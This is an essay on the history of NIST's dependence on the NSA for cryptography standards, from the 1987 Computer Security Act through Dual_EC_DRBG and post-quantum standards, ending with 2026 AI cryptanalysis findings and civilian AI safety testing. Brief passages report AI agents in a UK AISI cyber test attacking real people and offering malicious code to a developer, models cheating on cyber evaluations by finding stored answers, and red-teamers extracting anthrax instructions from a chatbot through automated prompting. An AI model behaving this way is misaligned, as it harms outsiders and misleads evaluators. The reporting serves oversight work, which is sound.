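The act mostly failed to keep civilian encryption standards out of the NSA's hands. It made NBS, soon to be renamed NIST, responsible for standards to protect the government's unclassified computer data, with the NSA as an adviser. But in 1989 NIST signed an agreement that let the NSA delay NIST projects before they became public. The NSA designed both of the main encryption standards that NIST proposed over the next five years.

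### The 1984 directive

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which put NBS's standards for civilian agencies' computers and the NSA's protection of classified systems under one national security structure. The directive's unclassified text, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), covered "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It also gave the NSA's director the power to "review and approve all standards" for securing computers and communications.

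NBS could still issue security standards, but only if a steering group approved them. The national security adviser chaired the group, which included the CIA's director and the defense secretary but not the commerce secretary, who oversaw NBS. Commerce had one vote on a lower committee of about 20 members, where the Defense Department and the armed services had at least eight.

The directive addressed a real weakness. Foreign governments were intercepting American communications, and many civilian agencies protected their computers badly. In its 1985 testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*, Congress's General Accounting Office called the directive a positive step toward a policy for protecting sensitive information, but said it did not clearly define "sensitive."

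In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which defined sensitive information very broadly. The definition included information that could harm "other federal government interests," such as economic, agricultural and law enforcement interests, so a forecast of the wheat harvest could have qualified. NBS's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

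*Information Security and Privacy in Network*, a 1994 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the backlash. Witnesses warned that the NSA might apply the label to commercial databases about federal laws and policies. Businesses doubted that the NSA understood their needs. The bankers who opposed replacing DES feared that the NSA might control the new cipher's keys and that banks could not use the cipher abroad because it was classified.

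The administration withdrew Poindexter's policy in 1987, as Congress considered a bill to reverse NSDD-145. NSA official Clinton Brooks later wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 and removed NBS from the field. The memo became public through a records request, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC.

### What Congress gave to each agency

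The *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made NBS responsible for developing security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The Commerce Secretary would issue the standards and could make them binding on agencies. The NSA kept its authority over classified systems, and the act also excluded certain unclassified military and intelligence systems.

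NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only "to the extent that the National Bureau of Standards determines" that they suited sensitive civilian data. For example, if the NSA recommended a cipher that required a guarded room and cleared staff, NBS could decide it was impractical for a Social Security office and choose another.

Congress had considered a weaker version in which the NSA would have written the technical guidelines and NBS would have had to use them. The House Committee on Government Operations objected that NBS would be left with administrative rules and physical security, such as locks on doors. It also argued that the Defense Department naturally tends to restrict information, so it would be "almost impossible for the Department to strike an objective balance" between secrecy and free exchange.

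The act gave the NSA several ways to give its views. Agencies had to send it their security plans for comment, and it had at least one seat on a new advisory board of outside experts and federal officials. It could also ask the president to change or reject a standard. The president had to make that decision personally, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

But the act provided no money for NBS's new duties. It also did not require NBS to publish the NSA's advice, so outsiders could not tell whether NBS had weighed it or simply followed it.

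### The 1989 memorandum

The two agencies then negotiated how they would work together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (March 1989) reported that they had signed a memorandum of understanding. Vice Admiral W.O. Studeman signed as the NSA's director, and Kammer, who had criticized the Poindexter policy two years earlier, signed as NIST's acting director.

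The memorandum created a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three chosen by each agency. Before NIST disclosed any security technique it planned to develop for sensitive data, the group had to check that the technique was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved.

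| | President's veto under the 1987 act | Review under the 1989 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After NIST has developed a standard | Before NIST discloses its plans |
| Who decides | The president, personally | The two agencies, then the two secretaries, then the president |
| Public notice | To Congress and in the Federal Register | None required |
| Effect of a disagreement | None unless the president acts | NIST's work on the matter stops |

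The NSA could therefore get what it wanted just by delaying. Suppose NIST proposed research on a new way to send encryption keys and the NSA's three members objected. After 60 days, NIST would have to drop the idea or persuade the Commerce Secretary to challenge the Defense Secretary over a little-known technical project.

Other clauses also favored the NSA. NIST had to request the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical procedures that ciphers use. It also had to accept the NSA's security ratings of certain computer systems without evaluating the systems itself. Socolar (1989), a senior GAO official, told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that NIST appeared to have granted the NSA more than the consulting role set out in the act. But Socolar acknowledged that a determined Commerce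 Secretary might still keep control, regardless of the memorandum's terms.

The NSA's defense was that publication cannot be undone. Brooks told OTA that if the agency waited until NIST announced a standard, the technology would already be "out." A president could reject the standard, but foreign governments and criminals could still use the published method. This is a good reason to consult the NSA early, but not to stop NIST's work during a disagreement or keep the disagreement from Congress.

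Officials from both agencies also told OTA that nobody had ever used the act's appeal to the president, which they took as a sign that the relationship worked well. The lack of appeals could equally mean that NIST gave way early. In 1989, NIST asked the NSA to help develop a standard for generating unpredictable DES keys. According to a NIST memorandum cited in GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), one of the NSA's chief concerns was that the standard would help private companies protect their data better. The NSA refused, and NIST did not develop the standard.

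### The Digital Signature Standard

A digital signature lets the recipient of an electronic message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check the signature.

Some public-key systems can encrypt as well as sign messages. This solves a problem with ciphers such as DES, in which both parties need the same secret key and must find a safe way to share it. One party can encrypt the DES key with the other's public key and send it over an open line. RSA, a commercial system, could be used both to send keys this way and to sign messages.

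NBS had first asked for public-key algorithms in 1982 but ended the project at the NSA's request. NIST tried again in 1989 through the new working group, where NIST's own members preferred RSA because it could both sign and encrypt messages. Seven months after NIST first asked for help, the NSA presented its work, which left out RSA. The NSA then developed an algorithm that could sign messages but not encrypt them or exchange keys.

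NIST proposed this algorithm as the Digital Signature Standard in August 1991. GAO attributes the missing functions to concerns at the NSA and the FBI that good public encryption would make it harder to intercept messages. NIST had other reasons too. It wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties, and RSA was patented. One NIST official said the aim had been a technology that "did signatures—and nothing else—very well."

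Most private comments were negative. IBM, Apple, Lotus and Microsoft had already licensed RSA, and many companies expected to need one product for the government and another for everyone else. Critics also pointed out that RSA could verify signatures faster, which matters because a bank customer signs an electronic check once but several institutions may verify it. In December 1991 the advisory board created by the 1987 act voted to tell NIST that the standard had grave problems.

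NIST did respond to one technical criticism by raising the maximum key length from 512 bits to 1,024. It could do so because it had published the algorithm and outsiders had studied it. But it did not add key exchange, and the Commerce Department issued the final standard in May 1994, 12 years after the first request for algorithms.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the NSA's next design, an encryption chip for telephones called Clipper. It would scramble calls but let the government unscramble them with legal authorization. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, which allows nearly 17 million times as many keys as DES. The cipher was classified, and manufacturers could get it only inside tamper-resistant chips.

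Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. NIST would hold one part and an office of the Treasury Department the other, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip transmitted a block of data that identified it. Police with a wiretap order could use this data to request both parts of that chip's key and decrypt the call.

The FBI argued that widespread strong encryption would make lawful wiretaps useless. James Kallstrom, an FBI official, told Congress in 1994 that court-authorized surveillance had led to more than 22,000 convictions over ten years, and that police often needed to understand a call at once to prevent a violent crime. The NSA's director, J.M. McConnell, said his agency's work depended on collecting and understanding foreign communications. Clipper's supporters also argued that it gave law-abiding users better protection than DES and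 that nobody had to buy it.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that the government would be irresponsible to promote a standard that defeated wiretaps when it had a way to preserve them. Whitfield Diffie, a longtime critic of DES, replied that the government could regulate encryption later if it became a serious problem, because people replace electronic equipment quickly. He warned that an agency with built-in access to everyone's calls would not easily give it up.

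When the NSA proposed key escrow in 1990, NIST rejected it because the algorithm was secret and could not run in software. In 1993 Clinton ordered the Commerce Department to write a standard for it anyway. NIST received comments from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) describes them as almost universally negative. Commenters objected to the secret cipher, the NSA's role, the threat to privacy and the likely loss of foreign sales. The Commerce Department approved the standard in February 1994.

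To answer doubts about Skipjack, the government let five outside experts study it in secret. The group, which included Denning and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, reported no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. But in June 1994 newspapers reported that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found a flaw in a different part of the system. A determined user could keep the encryption while defeating the feature that let police listen. OTA thought that a more open review might have dealt with such problems before the standard came out.

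Clipper sold poorly outside the government. AT&T offered a Clipper telephone device for about $1,100, and the Justice Department bought 9,000 of them. For about the same price, AT&T also sold a version that used its own cipher and gave the government no keys. The Federal Reserve stayed with DES. In July 1994 Vice President Gore said the administration would consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks, including unclassified ciphers and software. Companies and foreign customers had little reason to choose a chip whose encryption the American government could unlock, and Clipper never became a commercial standard.

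### Who led, and why the act was not enough

GAO concluded in November 1993 that NIST "follows NSA's lead" in developing certain cryptographic standards. OTA found the next year that events since the act had "not convincingly demonstrated NIST's leadership." Neither office judged whether the security concerns behind the NSA's advice were sound. GAO did not evaluate them, and OTA's staff did not use classified information.

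NIST did sometimes refuse the NSA's proposals, though it had much more trouble getting the NSA to accept its own. In 1987 the NSA recommended limiting DES to financial transactions, but NIST renewed the standard in 1988 without that limit. NIST also resisted key escrow until the president intervened.

One reason was a shortage of people. In 1987 NBS's computer security program had a staff of 16 and $1.1 million from Congress. The NSA's overall budget was secret, but Diffie and the computer scientist Susan Landau later put its unclassified computer security program in the same period at about 300 employees and $40 million. By 1993 NIST's program had grown to 35 people and $3.9 million. Another $2.1 million, about a third of the program's total funding, came from other agencies, mainly the Defense Department. A NIST official told GAO that the agency could not develop and evaluate cryptographic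 algorithms without help.

The act let NIST reject the NSA's advice, but NIST needed its own cryptographers to judge when to do so. NIST's managers could also give up some of their independence by signing an agreement with the NSA, without a vote in Congress. House members questioned the two agencies' 1989 memorandum at a hearing, and the agencies sent a letter of clarification, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no sign that they had changed the memorandum itself by 1994.

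The act also could not separate NIST from the president. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, so NIST could not keep resisting Clipper once the White House had chosen it. OTA suggested that when Congress relies on two executive agencies to balance security against other interests, the National Security Council and similar bodies will make the decision, usually out of public view. A law that made CAISI permanent would leave the center with the same weaknesses unless the law also provided enough expert staff and made it harder for other officials to stop the center's work in private.

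### The export rules

The 1987 act dealt with federal standards, so it did not change the NSA's influence over exports. The State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition, under the same law as weapons, while the Commerce Department ran a looser system for dual-use goods. The NSA reviewed products that could encrypt messages, decided which system applied to each, and decided which of those classed as munitions could be exported. Its detailed criteria were mostly classified, so companies had to infer them from earlier decisions or ask the NSA.

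In January 1992 the State Department proposed handing control of mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department, because it thought software sold in ordinary shops was impossible to control. The NSA objected and won. State instead set up a faster review for some products, but they could use only short keys. Two popular ciphers qualified with 40-bit keys, which an attacker could search about 65,000 times faster than 56-bit DES keys.

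Software companies argued that the export rules hurt American business without keeping encryption from foreigners. By April 1994 their trade association had counted 763 encryption products worldwide, 340 of them foreign, and had bought DES products from Denmark, Britain, Germany and Russia. Some companies left strong encryption out of their products rather than maintain separate domestic and export versions, so the rules also weakened products sold to Americans. The NSA maintained that the controls still protected its ability to read foreign communications. They may well have slowed the spread of encryption, as the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged, but the government published little evidence of how much.

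Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the dispute. The council's committee reported in May 1996, after 13 of the 16 members had received classified briefings. It concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information, and that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to police and intelligence work. It recommended relaxing export controls without abolishing them, making DES-strength products easy to export, and not pushing key escrow on the public.

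In November 1996 Clinton ordered most commercial encryption moved from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce, a civilian department, became responsible for the export licenses, but the Defense Department still helped review them and the Justice Department began to do so. For the next two years, companies could export new 56-bit products only if they promised to develop systems that let the government recover keys. The administration lifted most limits on exporting commercial encryption in January 2000, though companies still had to submit many products for a technical review.

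## Can a civilian standards body rely on an intelligence agency's expertise?

A civilian standards body can rely on an intelligence agency's expertise if it has enough experts of its own to judge the agency's advice and acts when outsiders find fault with that advice. NIST met both conditions when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), between 1997 and 2001, to replace DES. A few years later it accepted a random-number generator from the NSA without finding out where the generator's constants came from. Outside researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose those constants could have made the output predictable, but NIST kept recommending the generator until 2013.

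### An open competition for a new cipher

NIST announced in January 1997 that it would replace DES. It consulted outside cryptographers on the requirements before issuing a formal call that September. Anyone in the world could enter. Each cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and the winner had to give up royalties. Entrants also had to explain their design choices. IBM had kept its design choices for DES secret at the NSA's request.

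| Stage | Date | Ciphers in the running |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions arrive | June 1998 | 21 |
| First round of public review | August 1998 to April 1999 | 15 that met the entry requirements |
| Second round | August 1999 to May 2000 | 5 finalists |
| Selection | October 2000 | 1 |
| Final standard | November 2001 | 1 |

NIST published its criteria in advance, ranking security first, then cost (including speed and memory use), then features such as simplicity and flexibility. It invited everyone to attack the candidates, and the entrants had good reason to attack their rivals' ciphers. During the first conference, in August 1998, a group that included Biham and Shamir found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta.

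At the last conference, in April 2000, NIST asked the audience to rate the five finalists. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 86 favorable ratings and 10 unfavorable ones. IBM's entry got 13 favorable and 84 unfavorable. NIST's staff made the decision themselves. They too chose Rijndael, and they published a long report explaining why.

The NSA was one of many advisers to NIST. It simulated how the five AES finalists would perform on computer chips and published the results. It also told NIST that any of them would be secure enough for the government's unclassified data. Nobody outside the government knows everything the NSA said in private, but it would have had trouble steering NIST toward a weak cipher while rival teams were trying to break every candidate. In 2003 the government approved AES for classified information, with longer keys required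 for Top Secret material.

AES has held up well, even against AI. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on a version of AES shortened from the usual 10 rounds to 7 in July 2026, breaking a record that had stood since 2013. The new attack still needs about 40 million trillion trillion messages chosen by the attacker, so it does not threaten anyone's data.

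The competition took almost five years, and it depended on a large group of academic cryptographers that had barely existed in the 1970s. An agency testing an unreleased AI model doesn't have time to let hundreds of outsiders attack the model, and it usually doesn't have permission either.

### A random-number generator with a possible master key

A cipher is secure only if its keys are hard to guess, and computers make those keys with random-number generators. Someone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

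In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. It uses points on an elliptic curve, where a point can be multiplied by a whole number to get another point. The multiplication is easy, but with a large enough curve, no publicly known method could recover the number from the result in a reasonable time.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s to get its output, and multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. An eavesdropper who sees the output cannot calculate s from it, so the next secret number should be safe.

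But suppose that whoever chose the points picked a private number, d, and made P equal to d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the generator's next secret number, which is enough to calculate all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. P and Q look like two ordinary points to anyone who doesn't know d.

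NIST had a warning before it published the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was essentially the public half of a random key pair. The private half would work as a master key. Johnson added that the NSA had blocked a more standard way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

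In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short conference talk that someone who knew d would need only about 32 bytes of output to predict the rest. They stressed that they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door, since they could not tell whether anyone had d. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator, which was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

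NIST left the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard despite the risk that the NSA had a backdoor into it. The standard described how users could generate their own elliptic curve points, which would have removed that risk, but products had to use the NSA's points to get federal certification.

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had written the standard for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and put a back door in it. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST dropped the generator from its draft recommendations in April 2014.

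The NSA has never publicly admitted having deliberately put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized. Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop support for the algorithm after a 2007 talk showed that a backdoor was possible was "regrettable."

Someone other than its designer can also exploit a back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own choice of the point Q, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced that point with another. Whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt customers' private connections.

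### The review of NIST

NIST's outside advisory committee asked seven experts to examine how this had happened. They included Ron Rivest, who helped invent the RSA cipher, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In its July 2014 report, the committee accepted that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but said NIST "must be in a position to assess and reject it when warranted." It called on NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more closely with academics and make its process more open. Rivest thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed Dual_EC_DRBG to leak users' keys to itself.

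In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing cryptographic standards. The rules commit NIST to publishing drafts for comment, using open competitions where they make sense, and acknowledging the NSA's contributions. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

NIST had no one with the knowledge and authority to say no to the NSA in either 2004 or 2007. It had published the generator in full, and outsiders found the problem in little more than a year, but openness alone did not prevent the failure.

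Hiring and keeping such people is still hard. A NIST official told CyberScoop that recent staff losses had set back work on its queue of encryption products to test, and that any progress had come "in spite of the loss."

### Making and breaking codes in one agency

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama proposed making the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected government systems, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group thought the NSA had a conflict of interest because it both made and broke codes, and worried that companies would not trust defenders who worked for a spy agency. It also advised the government to support encryption standards and not undermine them.

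Obama did not split the agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged the directorate with its eavesdropping arm. Its leaders argued that attackers and defenders need the same skills and learn from each other, which is also the main reason NIST wants the NSA's advice. In 2019 the NSA gave the defenders a separate organization again, the Cybersecurity Directorate, but kept it inside the agency.

Foreign experts had meanwhile become much less willing to trust the NSA's designs. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for devices with little computing power, and later proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Delegates from several countries objected, including those from the American allies Germany, Japan and Israel. Some mentioned Dual_EC_DRBG and complained that the NSA would not fully explain its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions,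 but the ISO's cryptography committee still ended the project in April 2018.

Nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions of Simon or Speck. The NSA may have offered two good ciphers and had them rejected because of its reputation. Another ISO committee adopted them later that year for radio tags. NIST then held its own open competition for small-device ciphers, and in 2023 it chose Ascon, designed by a team that began at an Austrian university.

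### The dispute over post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect most internet connections. In 2016 NIST asked for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and accepted 69 of the 82 entries into the first round. It published the first three of these standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

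Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago who had worked on competing entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. The next year he accused NIST of overstating the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM and of hiding how much the NSA had been involved. NIST disagreed with his security calculation and said its own staff had made the decisions.

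Bernstein's lawsuit shows that NIST had not earned back enough trust for critics to take its word about the NSA. Bernstein did not show that ML-KEM has a back door, and one like that in Dual_EC_DRBG would be hard to hide there. ML-KEM generates its main public numbers afresh for each key by a published method, so it has no equivalent of Dual_EC_DRBG's constants P and Q for someone to choose in advance.

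Cryptographers also disagree about hybrids, which combine an old system with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA does not require hybrids for classified systems and regards them as an added complication. Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies recommend them. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, NIST's October 2026 timetable allows certified products to use hybrids for exchanging keys, and deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030.

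### Two sets of AI discoveries in one week

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in both the new post-quantum systems and the older ones they are meant to replace. Anthropic published its results on the new systems after outsiders had examined them. The government and the companies kept the details of the other discoveries secret.

Anthropic sent its lattice results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The most important result was a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, found that the attack would need far more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which were already infeasible. The reviewers expected the attack to improve. They advised people to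 continue moving to post-quantum systems, encouraged hybrids, and urged NIST to standardize systems based on more varied mathematics.

Two days later the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about the other discoveries. In the version posted by the NSA, they said that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use," but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, did not sign the statement. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

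Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, publicly supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum systems (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Late on December 3, NIST (2026) said in a short statement that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also asked organizations to speed up their plans. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian points out that the statement seems to cover only the published lattice work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, only weeks after finishing the previous timetable, but named no affected algorithms.

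According to VandeHei, the companies had also briefed CAISI, NIST's own testing center, so NIST may have known more than it said. If CAISI shared what it learned with NIST's cryptographers, they may have been free to judge the findings but not to discuss them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency and the British counterpart to the NSA. It answered questions that the civilian standards body had not. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published work. Whitehouse had learned of it through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

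Everyone else had to guess from the NSA's wording. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) took the list of methods to remove as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) replied that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the methods it still allowed, so the list might reveal nothing new. Both are experienced engineers who read the same public document, and a bank deciding which systems to replace first could not have told which of them was right.

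In their December 5 announcement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The case for secrecy was stronger here than with Dual_EC_DRBG. Publishing a working attack on systems in daily use could help criminals and foreign governments before anyone could replace those systems. But NIST could have named the affected algorithms without explaining how to attack them, so that civilian users knew what to fix first. The government has not explained why it kept the names secret too, although a skilled adversary might learn where to look from a name alone.

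### The NSA's proposed rules for research

The NSA wants more control over future AI research on cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at its request, according to a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency has also shown AI companies draft rules under which people doing sensitive work would need security clearances and the NSA might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

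OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions because code-breaking is so important to national security. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Atomic scientists made much the same argument to senators in 1946.

A first look would give the NSA an advantage over NIST that it did not have in the AES competition, when NIST and the public saw the attacks at the same time. NIST would have to judge its own standards using whatever the NSA chose to pass on. The clearance rule could also shut out many of the people best able to check the NSA's advice. One Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Two Belgians, Daemen and Rijmen, designed AES, which the US government now uses to protect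 its secrets.

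## Can a civilian body test for security risks as well as an intelligence agency can?

A civilian body with enough money, staff and access to models can do most of the testing for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, as the UK AISI already does. Nuclear testing is harder outside the weapons program, because the information needed to check a model's answers is secret by law. Nobody outside government can compare CAISI with the NSA directly, since the NSA does not appear to have published an evaluation of any frontier model.

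### What an intelligence agency brings

The NSA watches foreign hackers and breaks into foreign networks itself, so it knows which parts of a real attack are hard. Suppose a model completes 20 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. A civilian tester can report that number, but an NSA analyst might also know that a foreign group attacking American power companies has been stuck for a year on a kind of step the model can do. That would make the model dangerous regardless of its average score.

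The agency can also test models on networks that are off limits to civilian testers. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the NSA has used Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks. Officials also told the newspaper that the agency was checking how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

An intelligence agency also has the advantage of isolated computers. In 2026 UK AISI found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports the institute's warning that its test design had encouraged the behavior. In one case Anthropic's Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real software developer, who refused it. The institute found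 no resulting harm. It searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model could not have reached the developer from a classified network with no internet connection, but a civilian laboratory can disconnect its computers too.

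Security agencies have long experience of guarding secrets, but they have sometimes failed. Three years after Edward Snowden's leaks, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers traced to the NSA. In 2017 attackers used one of these tools in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals.

Some tests are too dangerous for anyone to publish, and civilian testers already keep such material private. For example, a good set of questions about biological weapons, with correct answers, would serve as a manual for making such weapons.

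The NSA has revealed very little about how well it tests AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from a group that places technical experts in government, says the agency has one of the government's largest and strongest groups of cyber experts and that its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. The center's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, advertises "deep technical expertise" but gives no staff numbers, budget or test results. Under frontier models, the NSA news page lists a warning about Chinese companies copying American models and a joint statement by allied cyber agencies, neither of which is an evaluation.

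The lack of a public record does not show that the NSA tests badly, because an excellent secret testing program would leave just as little trace. But without that record, the case for the agency rests on its skill at hacking and defense, and measuring AI models takes other skills as well. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find a stored answer instead of breaking into the target, and a tester who doesn't read the records closely would count that as a successful attack. The institute also found that giving models more computing power raises their scores, so a tester who stops too early will underestimate them.

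### Which tests need secret knowledge

Most cyber tests can use public material, so the tester doesn't need a security clearance. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known Chrome flaw and the patch that fixed it, then scores how powerful an attack the model can build. Classified knowledge helps in judging whether a model could get past a well-defended target, because only a few agencies know what the best attackers can do and what the defenses would catch.

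That knowledge may become more important as models outgrow the simpler tests. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the newest models had beaten even the faster trend and were starting to exceed the limits of the institute's tests. UK AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. It can use commercial security products for much of this, but people who defend real networks can best judge whether the simulation is realistic.

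In biology, much of the dangerous knowledge is in scientific journals and the heads of specialists, not in classified files. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions after they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts.

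Finding out whether such instructions would work is a separate job. CAISI's private biology test scores how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that invents a detailed but useless recipe could therefore look as dangerous as one that gives a working recipe. Checking accuracy requires microbiologists and sometimes a laboratory. Health agencies, universities and the military all have both. An intelligence agency can add knowledge of what particular terrorists or foreign weapons programs have tried and where they failed.

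Chemistry is similar. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The questions avoid openly harmful requests and ask about procedures that could make either a useful product or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 models, which got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. A civilian agency and a company could do all this without classified data, though military chemists would know better which answers would help someone produce and store a nerve agent.

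Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for a civilian tester. The basic science is 80 years old, but according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, much of what is known about the most advanced American weapons is Top Secret. An uncleared physicist could tell whether a model explains fission correctly, but not whether its advice on a modern warhead is right. Under the legal category of Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946, a correct design detail that a model worked out might also be secret as soon as it appeared on the tester's screen.

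### How the Energy Department tested Claude

In April 2024 the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA's specialists could recognize a correct answer, and the secure setting meant they did not have to reveal secrets to the company's staff.

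After a year of this testing, the two sides started work on a safeguard. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share it with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

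Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked each label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

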